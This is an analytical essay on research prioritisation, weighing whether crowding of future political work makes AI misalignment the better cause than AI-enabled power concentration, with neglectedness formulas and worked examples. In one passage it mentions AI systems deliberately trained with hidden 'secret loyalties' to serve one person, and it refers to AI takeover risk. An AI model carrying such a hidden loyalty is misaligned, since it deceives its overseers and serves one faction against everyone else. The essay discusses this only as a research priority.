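# Will others take up the political risks of AI? Future crowding as a reason to work on misalignment now

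## What is the difference between being neglected now and being neglected when it matters?

The argument from future crowding concerns which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) people should work on first. Its proponents expect governments, campaigners and scholars to take up AI's political effects, such as unequal wealth and concentrated power, once those effects become visible. They expect a continuing shortage of people working on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They therefore conclude that someone committing a career or budget early should commit it to the technical problem.

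The argument comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or labour does the most good. In 2016, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ranked ten problem areas. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, it put risks from AI at the top and rated them over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. A member choosing a career that year who accepted the ranking still had to decide what to work on within the area. She could study how to keep a very capable system from acting against its developers' wishes, or what happens to wages, elections and the balance of power when such systems work as designed. Funders faced the same choice, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about it in 2016.

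### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Open Philanthropy (today Coefficient Giving) also created the tool that most people in the movement use for such decisions. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a calculation with three factors. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources go to the problem, and it serves as a guide to how much one more person or dollar would achieve. The three multiply:

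good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the quantity on the left. The third fraction represents neglectedness. One more person increases a field of ten by 10%, but a field of ten thousand by only 0.01%.

This only helps if a given percentage increase produces roughly the same progress in a small field as in a large one. The usual reason for thinking so is diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life, and private donors can find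 no obvious vaccination projects to fund, because large organisations such as Gavi have taken most of them. The area has become crowded, meaning that enough other people or money arrived to lower the value of one more contribution.

Research has no visible queue of projects ordered from best to worst, so it needs a different justification. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered one. If a problem is solved once total effort passes some threshold, and nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten, then each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 is as promising as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each added researcher-year is worth about a hundred times more in the first case. The argument is weaker when people know something about the difficulty, for instance that any solution requires a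 large, predictable amount of routine labour.

Additional people can also make earlier work more valuable. In an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Donny Feng argued that returns in many fields follow an S-shaped curve, with the first investments achieving little and later ones much more. Feng's examples of things that work better as more people adopt them include social norms and AI safety laws. An early campaigner for a law, for instance, may achieve almost nothing until many others join her. This makes it harder to compare political work with technical work by headcount.

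### Counting the people who have not arrived yet

The standard neglectedness scores measure present effort. 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by the people and dollars now at work on a problem, and the EA Forum's reference entry *Neglectedness* uses the resources "currently allocated". This is about right for some problems. A malaria net lasts two years, so the value of one more net depends on how many others people hand out in the same two years. A malaria vaccine is different because researchers need to invent it only once. In that case, as 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote, spending over the entire history of research into the question is what matters. Someone deciding today can observe only the spending that has already happened.

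At two in the afternoon on the day of a wedding in a village hall, the lunch plates are piling up, the boiler has broken, and nobody is dealing with either. The two jobs are equally neglected now, but forty relatives will come to wash up at ten that night, as they do at every wedding in the family, and none of them knows anything about boilers. If a guest with a free hour can help with the repair, the boiler is the better use of that hour. The advice changes if the caterers need the same plates at seven for a second sitting, because the relatives will come three hours too late.

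Present neglectedness is how few people are working on a problem now, which in the example is the headcount at two o'clock. Expected future neglectedness is how few resources the problem can be expected to have received in total by its deadline, including work by people who have not yet arrived. The deadline is the date after which further work can no longer change the outcome, which for the plates is seven o'clock. Forecasting future neglectedness therefore requires estimating both how many people will come and when the deadline will fall.

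Whether we count the people working on a problem today or those who will be working on it when it matters can outweigh every other factor in a comparison. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness and a problem with 10,000 gets 4, and every two points stand for a factor of ten. So a field of 100 people that will grow to 10,000 well before its deadline looks a hundred times more promising on today's count than on the later one, which is the count that bears on the decision. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to solve this difficulty. It advises readers to consider the future direction of resources as well as their present level, which leaves the forecasting to them.

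Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, observed that the product of the three factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but that people probably use looser ones. Oesterheld separated three meanings of "neglected". It can mean that extra resources would pay for more promising projects, that you care about the cause much more than the rest of society does, or that few people and dollars are going to it now. The first is close to what a decision-maker wants to know. People use the other two because they are easier to measure, but they matter only as proxies for the first. Inferring the first from them takes further work, since returns diminish at different rates in different fields. Oesterheld also said that an evaluator has to consider potential future contributions and decide where a cause begins and ends.

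*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for a world where human-level AI comes within twenty years with safety work for a world where it comes in the five decades after that. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute how many times as much work the later problem had received so far, and how many times as much it would have received in total by the time people needed a solution. Five estimates of the first ratio had a median of 3. Five estimates of the second had a median of 10, with a range from 1.4 to 30. Five guesses made without discussion are weak evidence for any particular figure, and Cotton-Barratt stressed how much they varied. Still, the median was about three times higher when the question covered all work rather than only past work.

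Later arrivals need not be human. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, an undated forum post, extends the count to work that future AI systems will do. Its author points out that ordinary usage gets in the way: someone can truthfully call the ethics of infinite populations neglected today while expecting AI to settle it later. The post's suggestion is to replace "neglected" with "non-puntable", meaning that people cannot leave the problem for later. Four features might make a problem non-puntable:

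- It has a deadline that falls before the AI labour arrives, as with safety tests that a company must finish before it launches a model.
- People need a solution before AI reaches a certain level of capability, perhaps the very level at which it could have helped.
- AI systems turn out to be bad at the task, or nobody can trust them with it.
- Nobody will assign AI systems to it, because the problem is obscure, low in status, taboo or contrary to the developers' interests.

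Applied to the choice of 2016, this list gives reasons for both options. Making AI systems pursue intended goals seems clearly to have the second feature, since people would want some assurance about a system before letting it do the research on its own safety. Preventing a small group from using AI to take power seems to have the fourth, since a company or government that stands to gain the power has little reason to use its best systems to help share it.

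### Misalignment, political issues and power concentration

The term "AI risk" has so far referred to three different things, and the argument from future crowding is only as strong as the distinctions between them.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The broad political issues are AI's effects on jobs, inequality, market dominance, surveillance and corporate influence. AI-enabled power concentration is the narrower risk that advanced AI lets a small group hold unchecked power over everyone else. Misalignment is a failure of control, but power concentration can happen even when AI systems obey their owners perfectly.

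Writers often separate the technical problem from the political ones. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists the alignment of system goals with human goals as one problem, and economic disruption, participation, responsible deployment, geopolitical disruption and governance as five others. Fewer writers treat power concentration as a danger separate from the rest of politics, but some do. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Dai lists it among the "non-takeover" risks of AI, which remain even if no AI system seizes control. Dai suspects that the economics of a world with artificial general intelligence may structurally favour concentrated power, and that there may be no good solution. If so, low tractability is a reason to hesitate over working on the problem, regardless of how many others will work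 on it.

Because the broad and narrow political categories overlap, it is easy to count people who work only on the broad one as working on the narrow one. A lawyer who drafts severance rules for translators replaced by AI is working on a broad political issue. Her rules may help translators a great deal without doing anything to stop a head of state from replacing soldiers who might refuse an order with machines that will not. 80,000 Hours warns that comparisons go wrong unless scale and neglectedness refer to the same problem. That would happen here if someone took the stakes from power concentration, where the loss could be permanent, but counted everyone in the wider debate about AI and society.

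One can also make the opposite mistake and overlook work on neighbouring problems, which often helps without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few researchers study prevention directly, yet most of the progress has probably come from the much larger field of biomedical research. Competition law or rules on surveillance might help with power concentration in the same way. One therefore needs to estimate the relevance share, the fraction of newly arriving effort that bears on the specific risk. Cotton-Barratt's model can include this share because he weighted all resources by relevance before adding them up.

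### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument can take a form in which each step is open to separate checking:

1. The political risks of AI will become salient, that is, prominent to the public, the press and decision-makers.
2. Once they are salient, governments, civil society and scholars will work on them.
3. Enough of that work will address the risk that matters, AI-enabled power concentration.
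4. It will arrive before the deadline for that risk.
5. Misalignment will not attract comparable help before its own deadline.

Therefore, other things being equal, one more unit of early work achieves more on misalignment than on AI-enabled power concentration.

"Other things being equal" covers the two factors that the premises leave out, scale and tractability. Someone who thinks power concentration is a much larger danger than misalignment, or a much easier one to reduce, can accept all five premises and still choose to work on power concentration. Feng distinguishes two justifications for preferring neglected problems, diminishing returns and the expectation that nobody else will do the same work. The argument from future crowding needs both, because it forecasts that others will take up power concentration and relies on diminishing returns to conclude that their work will make an early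 contribution less valuable.

Each of the first four premises is plausible, but they form a chain, which is weaker than it looks. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. Premises 1 and 2 are the easiest to believe, and the ones that headlines and new laws would seem to confirm. But new AI laws, however many, would have no bearing on premise 3 if none of them made it harder for a few people to hold unchecked power.

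Premise 5 is a forecast about a different group of people, and it was open to doubt from the start. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that a decade of early work on making self-improving AI safer could turn out to be wasted, possibly because it "was going to get done anyway by mainstream AI research". That would be crowding on the technical side. In favour of the premise, Feng notes that money moves quickly between fields while skilled people take years to train, and that AI safety may lack qualified researchers more than it lacks capital. A sudden rise in public concern could therefore increase the budgets of safety laboratories long before they could find the researchers to hire.

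Given the word "comparable" in premise 5, the argument can work even if misalignment does not stay a tiny field. If technical safety grew tenfold by its deadline while relevant work on power concentration grew a hundredfold, accounting for that growth would shift the comparison of starting headcounts tenfold in favour of misalignment. If both grew tenfold, future crowding would give no reason to prefer either.

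## Who expected others to take up the political risks of AI?

Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came close to the argument from future crowding without making it. He gave job loss and inequality lower priority than misalignment, partly because they were less neglected. But he put the use of AI by people seeking power in the same higher-priority group as misalignment. Two later writers who compared how neglected different AI problems were leaned the other way, and wanted more people to work on the social and political ones. The five-premise argument is therefore mostly a reconstruction from claims that several people made for different purposes.

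### Karnofsky's three kinds of risk

Karnofsky was explaining why Open Philanthropy would spend much of its senior staff's time on AI that year. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He then sorted the risks into three kinds:

- Misuse risks, in which authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seeking people and institutions get hold of enormously powerful technology.
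- Accident risks, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal in ways that its developers find hard to detect or prevent. This is roughly what later writers call misalignment.
- Other risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality and leaves many people with poorer jobs.

Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on the last kind, and Karnofsky gave three reasons. Such risks would probably develop gradually, with opportunities to respond. Their potential damage was less extreme and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. They were also "somewhat less neglected than the other risks". He added that the ranking could easily change as his staff learned more.

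The remark about neglect sounds most like future crowding, but Karnofsky was comparing the attention that each kind of risk was getting in 2016. His point would stand even if nobody else ever started working on the political risks. The remark about damage concerns scale, which the argument from future crowding sets aside with the words "other things being equal". Anyone persuaded by that remark can rank inequality lower without forecasting what governments or campaigners will do.

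The remaining reason, gradual development, does concern the future. If a harm builds up over many years, people who notice it late can still help before the deadline. This is premise 4, applied to inequality. However, Karnofsky did not say who would respond, whether legislators, unions or economists.

Slow change is also less reassuring if it takes away people's means of responding, because a harm that arrives gradually can then be permanent. Today the most valuable resource in the world is people, and no fortune lets its owner control what the next generation will want or do. This is one reason we can infer little about the present distribution of wealth from that of a thousand years ago. Suppose instead that machines do nearly all productive work and human wages fall below subsistence. Wealth would then consist of machines, land and ideas, which an owner can keep and reinvest. Someone who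 held 1% of the world's resources, and reinvested as patiently as the other owners, might still hold about 1% centuries later. There would then be a deadline for addressing inequality after all, somewhere around the time when workers lost their bargaining power. This reasoning is speculative, and it assumes that owners keep control of their machines and that states neither tax nor seize much of the wealth.

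### Where he put the seizure of power

Karnofsky thought the potential damage from misuse was "nearly limitless" and could have lasting or even permanent effects on the whole world. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in different scenarios, and he was particularly interested in frameworks for reducing future misuse. Nearer-term questions about surveillance and drones might be a starting point.

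Misuse in this sense is broader than AI-enabled power concentration, since it includes terrorists who want to destroy rather than rule. But it clearly includes a head of state who uses AI to escape every check on his power. Anyone who cites Karnofsky's post as a reason to leave power concentration to others is therefore applying his point about job loss to a risk he ranked separately and higher. The post does not support premise 3, the claim that enough of the new political effort will go to power concentration.

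His clearest forecast of crowding, elsewhere in the post, was that many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and risks of transformative AI once it was very close. He expected them to work on increasing the benefits and reducing the risks, including accidents as much as misuse. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, partly because he expected people to take measures against it. One of his reservations was that well-funded AI laboratories might pursue "essentially all relevant angles" and make Open Philanthropy's own work superfluous. If awareness of every risk grows in the same proportion, it gives no reason to favour work on misalignment over work on power concentration.

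He did have some evidence that the risks were getting little attention from technical researchers at the time. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers for a conversation and spoken to 25 of them, mostly tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Most did not seem to have spent significant time on the potential risks. This is evidence about the supply of interested researchers in 2016, but it is little help in predicting the supply at the deadline.

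Karnofsky also had two reasons for caution about political work, or for starting with technical work, that didn't depend on how many people worked on each. The first was that political work could backfire. He worried that people paid to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which could lead to premature regulation. He was still open to funding careful public analysis of when governments should intervene, including analysis that concluded they should not.

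His other reason was that early technical work could help show how serious accident risks were, which researchers disagreed about widely. If the work turned up promising ways to reduce those risks, attention could move to misuse, which he thought would be good. If it showed that the problem was hard, the work would be all the more valuable. On this view, early technical work helps direct the people who come later, and some of them work on misuse because of what it found. In the argument from future crowding, they turn to misuse whatever the technical work finds, because the political risks have become impossible to ignore.

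### Open Philanthropy's assessment of 2015

A year earlier, staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had written a shorter assessment of the same cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It included a suggestion from Dario Amodei, one of the organisation's scientific advisers, who was then a research scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and now heads the AI developer Anthropic. If one country expected another to acquire AI that could improve or even automate military management and strategy, Amodei argued, the expectation alone might upset nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be "one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI", though also among the hardest to address.

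Staff took a similar view of the wider class of risks, in which governments or other organisations use AI as a weapon or for social control. They thought these might be as important as losing control of an AI system. They noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the most active organisations in the area, had not made these risks a major focus. Staff listed unemployment caused by technology separately, among concerns they had not examined closely.

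In 2015, the few specialists in AI risk seem to have neglected misuse of AI by the powerful more than misalignment. Amodei's example was mainly about military rivalry between states, which differs from a small group ruling without checks. Still, anyone choosing a problem by how neglected it was at the time would have had a reason to work on the political risks, and the main reason to hesitate would have been their low tractability.

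The same assessment contains the clearest statement of future crowding in any of these texts. Staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. They saw a substantial danger that others would do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, and that early effort would then be redundant or inefficient. But they applied this worry to all work on AI risk, including technical research.

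They replied that some risks might come sooner than expected, that a mature research effort takes a long time to build and might have to be in place years before advanced AI, and that early work might shape the field for decades. These replies were just as general, and someone could use each of them to argue for starting early on power concentration.

Staff also had a sign of how quickly researchers might come forward once there was money. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. Its call for proposals covered law, ethics and economics as well as computer science, so these figures do not measure interest in misalignment alone. But they suggest that a lack of money partly explained the shortage of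 funded research in 2015.

### Critch's scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030

Andrew Critch (2020) tried to forecast neglect directly in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020. He gave ten research areas a neglect score out of ten for 2015, 2020 and 2030, and called the scores entirely subjective. He defined neglect as how far technical progress in an area fell short of what he thought the area needed. The scores did not measure how much people talked about an area, though he accepted that talk can bring in researchers and so predict later progress. The table gives seven of the ten areas.

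| Research area | What researchers in it study | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How machines can learn what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | How to make an AI system's reasoning intelligible | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to stop a system causing harm in the course of a task | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 9 | 8 | 7 |
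| Fairness | How to keep a system's decisions fair | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch rated interpretability and accountability equally helpful for preventing risks on the scale of human extinction, and equally neglected in 2015. By 2030, he expected a three-point gap in neglect between them. He thought interpretability would become less neglected because companies would find that they could develop products faster if their own engineers understood the systems better. Preference learning was already well supplied with research because advertisers depended on it. He gave no such commercial reason for accountability, which aims in part to let outsiders restrain those same companies.

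Critch's view was nearly the reverse of premise 5. He said that about half his motivation for writing was a concern that alignment research, which usually deals with one AI system and one human user, would not be enough to keep humanity safe. In 2011 he had become convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work, which most AI researchers considered premature. In 2020 he felt the same way about alignment. He expected it to take off during the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on how AI systems fit into society, which many alignment researchers considered premature. The Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* covers which alignment problems he thought industry would solve on its own and which it would not.

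An area's neglect score does not depend simply on whether the area is technical or social. Agent foundations, which is as technical as any area on the list, has the highest forecast for 2030. Critch thought that MIRI's small staff produced about half the world's progress in it, and he did not expect universities to add much. Fairness, a social topic, gets only 2. The forecasts seem to depend on whether somebody outside the field has a reason to pay for the work. A company has an obvious reason to want a model that its engineers can debug, and much less reason to want a general theory of agency.

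Fairness research also shows that a busy field may contribute little to a specific problem. Critch expected the excitement about fairness to continue, but he considered research on it for the sake of society-wide safety "quite neglected". In this report's terms, the field had grown, but its relevance share was small.

His definition of neglect considers how much a field's work is needed as well as how many people do it. He expected computational social choice to become more popular as technology companies came under pressure over decisions that affect whole societies, but also more necessary, because powerful AI would raise new questions about how societies should make decisions. The two trends nearly cancel, so the score falls by only one point in ten years. The argument from future crowding assumes that newcomers will make an early contribution less valuable, but they may not if the problem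 grows about as fast as the field.

Critch accepted something like premises 1 and 2. He expected "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure to make AI produce or avoid certain effects, to arise over the following ten to thirty years. But he took this as a reason to start early. A new law or professional standard usually has to look technically achievable before anyone will adopt it. If the methods for meeting a demand are ten years of research away rather than one, companies can more easily claim that it can't be met. Computer scientists who start before the public asks can remove that excuse. On this reasoning, early work on the political side is more valuable because others are expected to take it up later.

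Much of this may not be a job for computer scientists, because whether an AI company has to answer to anyone depends heavily on courts, regulators and legislators. They could do most of what is needed while the research field called accountability stayed tiny, or the field could flourish without any regulator using its work. The size of a research field is therefore imperfect evidence of how neglected its problem is.

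Critch, too, was less concerned about power concentration than about a society too fast and complicated for people to oversee. He expected companies to sell their most powerful systems rather than hoard them, because selling brings in money and information, while hoarding would look antisocial and annoy political elites. Advanced AI would then spread fairly widely. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about this, and if he is, the case in which a few people keep the best systems to themselves needs a separate forecast.

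It is hard to say how well Critch's forecasts have done. 2030 is still ahead, and because he scored progress against need, counting papers, researchers or laws would not settle the matter. Someone would have to judge again how much each area needs, and Critch's critics might have disagreed with him about that in 2020.

### Davidson and Hadshar on power concentration

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, studies how a small group could use AI to seize a country. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he ranked such coups second in importance among the dangers of advanced AI, behind a takeover by AI systems themselves. After accounting for neglectedness, he considered coups more important than AI takeover for the next person deciding what to work on. He estimated about a 10% chance of AI takeover and about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled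 coup in the United States, but warned that the coup figure was "very made up".

This is the opposite of what the argument from future crowding recommends, and Davidson did not address that argument in the interview. He seems to have been thinking about how neglected the work was at the time. One of his examples was detecting secret loyalties, which someone deliberately trains into an AI system so that it serves one person without others knowing. He said that many researchers had studied systems that become misaligned by accident, but very few had put comparable effort into finding loyalties that someone had planted and was trying to hide. The example also shows that work on power concentration can be as technical as work on misalignment, and can draw on the same small pool of specialists.

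Davidson predicted that detecting secret loyalties would one day be commercially important, since governments would want guarantees about the systems they bought, but he still urged technical researchers to start now. He also thought the world might have "woken up" and put checks in place by the time anyone could plant such a loyalty. On AXRP he gave this as one reason his probability of a coup was not higher.

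If the world responds to the risk of coups, less risk remains and more people share the work of reducing it. A forecast of future neglectedness needs to include both effects. Davidson's 10% covers the first. His judgement that coups matter more on the margin than AI takeover appears to rest on how few people work on coups today, so it leaves out the second. Whether including it would reverse his ranking depends on how many people start working on coups, and how many start working on AI takeover in the meantime.

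His colleague Rose Hadshar wrote the 2025 profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, while discussing checks and balances, she asked whether people would simply coordinate to stop extreme power concentration, given that nobody really wants it. She answered that her big worry was that people might lose the ability to understand what was going on, either because technology was changing too quickly or because powerful people were deliberately creating confusion. She was considering the optimistic expectation that others will respond as a reason to think the risk is low, not as a reason to work on misalignment instead.

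### What a reader has to add

Two changes would turn Karnofsky's 2016 ranking into the argument from future crowding. The first is to move power concentration from the misuse category to the one with inequality and job loss, on the ground that all three are political. The second is to apply his expectation that many people will be alert to AI's risks much more strongly to the political ones, so that misalignment still has too few people working on it.

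Both changes have some merit. Campaigners who start with the wealth of AI companies may well go on to ask what that wealth can buy. Public alarm can also produce demands for a law much sooner than it can produce alignment researchers, who need the years of training that Feng mentioned. But these are claims about how institutions and labour markets behave, and Karnofsky made neither. He could have been right to give inequality lower priority in 2016 even if the political response to AI never addresses unchecked power. Some people may have made both changes privately when they chose what to work on, but we cannot learn how many from published texts.

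## When does future crowding favor working on misalignment now?

Anyone who makes both changes to Karnofsky's ranking expects many people to take up the political risks and few to take up misalignment. That forecast alone doesn't settle where one more person should work. The answer also depends on how relevant the newcomers' work is, when it arrives, and what an early start can achieve that a late one cannot. A short formula combines these:

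value of one unit of work now = m × V × s ÷ E

A unit can be any fixed amount of work, such as one person working for a year. The symbols stand for the following:

- E is all the relevant work that people will have done on the risk by its deadline, including what they have done already.
- V is the stakes, meaning how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem, scaled down for the chance that the problem never arises.
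- s is tractability, or how much of the problem a given percentage increase in work would solve.
- m is the early-work multiplier. If a unit of work today achieves as much as three units done just before the deadline, m is 3.

The division by E comes from logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of work does about the same amount of good. The total benefit is V × s × log E, so its slope is V × s ÷ E.

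Cotton-Barratt used nearly the same formula to compare safety work for early and late AI. His full version also included a term for uncertainty about a problem's difficulty, but he thought it would rarely matter much. If the plausible difficulties of one problem span six orders of magnitude and those of another span three, the term changes the comparison by a factor of two at most, whereas E can differ between two fields by a factor of hundreds.

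Whether returns are logarithmic is partly an empirical question. Cotton-Barratt's essay on what he called the law of logarithmic returns gives the example of new drugs in the United States. Approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady pace while research resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though he accepted that other causes may contribute. He expected the law to fail at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. He also cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the number of all contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in young ones. With square-root returns, one more unit in a field four times as large is worth half as much, compared with a quarter as much under logarithmic returns. The study of AI-enabled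 power concentration is a young field, so crowding may reduce the value of work there more slowly than the logarithmic formula implies.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let m, V and s be the same for both risks, so that only E differs. People have so far put 1,000 units of work into misalignment and 50 into AI-enabled power concentration.

| Case | E for misalignment | E for power concentration | Where one more unit is worth more |
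|---|---|---|---|
| Work done so far | 1,000 | 50 | Power concentration, 20 to 1 |
| Totals by the deadline | 5,000 | 20,000 | Misalignment, 4 to 1 |
| Same totals, 25% of the political work relevant | 5,000 | 5,000 | Equal |
| Same totals, 2% of the political work relevant | 5,000 | 400 | Power concentration, 12.5 to 1 |
| Earlier deadline, all work relevant | 2,000 | 500 | Power concentration, 4 to 1 |

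The second row shows what to expect if the argument from future crowding is right. Work on misalignment grows fivefold, work on power concentration grows four hundredfold, and the ranking flips. This happens only if the growth factor for political work, divided by the growth factor for misalignment work, is larger than the present gap. If the gap is 20 to 1 and misalignment work grows fivefold, relevant work on power concentration must grow more than a hundredfold. If it grew fiftyfold, people in the field would see a huge influx, but power concentration would still be the better place for the next person.

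In the fourth row, there are still 20,000 people doing political work, but only 400 of them work on whether a small group could rule unchecked. A lawyer who drafts severance rules for translators, for example, counts toward the 20,000 but not the 400. The break-even relevance share is the misalignment total divided by the political total, 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or 25%. Future crowding favors working on misalignment if the relevant share of political work is above 25%, and on power concentration if it is below.

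This threshold depends on the other terms. If the stakes in power concentration were twice as high, the break-even share would rise to 50%. If instead half of the 5,000 units that people class as misalignment work concerned something else, such as keeping chatbots polite, the share would fall to 12.5%. Advocates on either side therefore need to apply the same test of relevance to both fields.

The 25% figure holds whenever the two problems share the same curve of diminishing returns, logarithmic or not, because equal amounts of relevant work then make the next unit equally valuable. But the size of a lead depends on the curve. With square-root returns, the 4-to-1 lead in the second row becomes 2 to 1, and the 12.5-to-1 lead in the fourth becomes about 3.5 to 1.

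### Deadlines and doubt

In the last row of the table, an earlier deadline removes 60% of the work on misalignment and 97.5% of the work on power concentration. Power concentration loses more because the example assumes that the political crowd arrives late, after the danger has become obvious. Such a crowd offers little protection if the danger becomes obvious only a year before it is irreversible.

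A later deadline also gives others more time to take up misalignment. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that a later date gives governments and philanthropists longer to notice the danger of AI takeover and spend money on it, which makes the world more likely to deal with it adequately without the present AI safety community. If so, 5,000 may be too low a total for misalignment in the long-deadline cases.

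Since nobody knows the deadline, a decision-maker has to average over several. As Cotton-Barratt noted, the quantity to average is 1/E rather than the totals, and the choice can make a large difference. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gave about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred. Using 1 in 5 as the chance of the early deadline in the example, with totals of 2,000 and 500, leaves 4 in 5 for the later one, with totals of 5,000 and 20,000.

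The average totals are then 4,400 for misalignment and 16,100 for power concentration, so misalignment appears to lead by 3.7 to 1. Averaging 1/E instead gives power concentration a lead of about 1.7 to 1. The early scenario is less likely, but a unit of work on power concentration is worth forty times as much in that scenario as in the late one, because so few people would have worked on the problem by the early deadline. Power concentration leads if the chance of the early deadline is above about 9%.

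Doubt about relevance has a similar effect. Under the later deadline, a chance of about 6% that only 2% of the 20,000 units will be relevant, rather than all of them, is enough to eliminate misalignment's 4-to-1 lead. By comparison, someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true accepts a 59% chance that at least one is false.

These results make the argument from future crowding look fragile, but two points count in its favour. First, the total for misalignment is uncertain too, and any chance that it stays far below 5,000 raises the value of working on it. Second, logarithmic returns give extreme weight to scenarios in which almost nobody has worked on a problem. With square-root returns instead, the 1 in 5 chance of an early deadline leaves the two risks nearly level, with misalignment about 8% ahead. So the argument can still hold if there is some doubt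 about whether others will take up the political risks, but its advocates need to be much more confident than "probably" that they will.

The formula also ranks only the next unit of work, which matters to large funders. In the 12.5-to-1 case, power concentration's lead would disappear once the field had received another 4,600 relevant units. A large funder would therefore spread its money so that the last dollar did equal good in each field. Ord took a similar view of AI timelines in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He agreed that work aimed at an early arrival is more neglected but favoured a balanced portfolio.

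### What an early start is worth

So far the early-work multiplier has been the same for both risks. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour describes five effects that can raise or lower the multiplier.

Nearsightedness lowers m. People who work long before a danger arrives cannot tell what form it will take, so they may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or spend years on something that later tools make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades ahead would have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. One of his reasons was that other people might have done the work anyway. E already accounts for this, so using a tenth as the value of m would count it twice.

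Course setting raises the multiplier because the sooner someone notices that a field is heading in the wrong direction and corrects it, the less work is wasted. Self-improvement raises it too. A person who trains early has more years to use the skill, and an organisation that becomes less likely to collapse benefits for as long as it exists.

The third effect that favours an early start is growth. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement which grows too quickly may change its core values or fall apart. The last effect is serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, like building a skyscraper one storey at a time, so extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

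He roughly estimates m at below 0.1 for some early research and around 10 for work that produces growth or a better direction. This hundredfold range comes from the kind of work rather than the choice of risk. Someone who chose the right risk could therefore lose the whole 12.5-to-1 advantage by doing the wrong kind of work on it.

When Ord wrote, he thought most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away. His median is now 2038, so nearsightedness should matter less and growth has less time to compound. He still defends slow projects such as books. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years removes only a fifth of its expected value. He recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

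In the same essay, Ord says that AI safety and governance are both likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this adds a multiplier to direct work now. In the formula, the effect comes from averaging 1/E, because only work done soon can help if the deadline is early. Since Ord applies the multiplier to both fields, it gives no reason to prefer work on misalignment.

The five effects probably differ between the two risks. Researchers can test ideas about misalignment on today's models, which reduces nearsightedness as long as later systems resemble them. Researchers' training takes years, so self-improvement matters a great deal. In political work, it is harder to foresee who will need restraining. Forethought expects the United States and China to be about equally likely front-runners if AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045. A law written around today's American companies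 could then fail to cover the front-runner. Course setting may be worth more in the political field, where most of the expected participants have yet to choose what to work on.

### Entering early to direct the crowd

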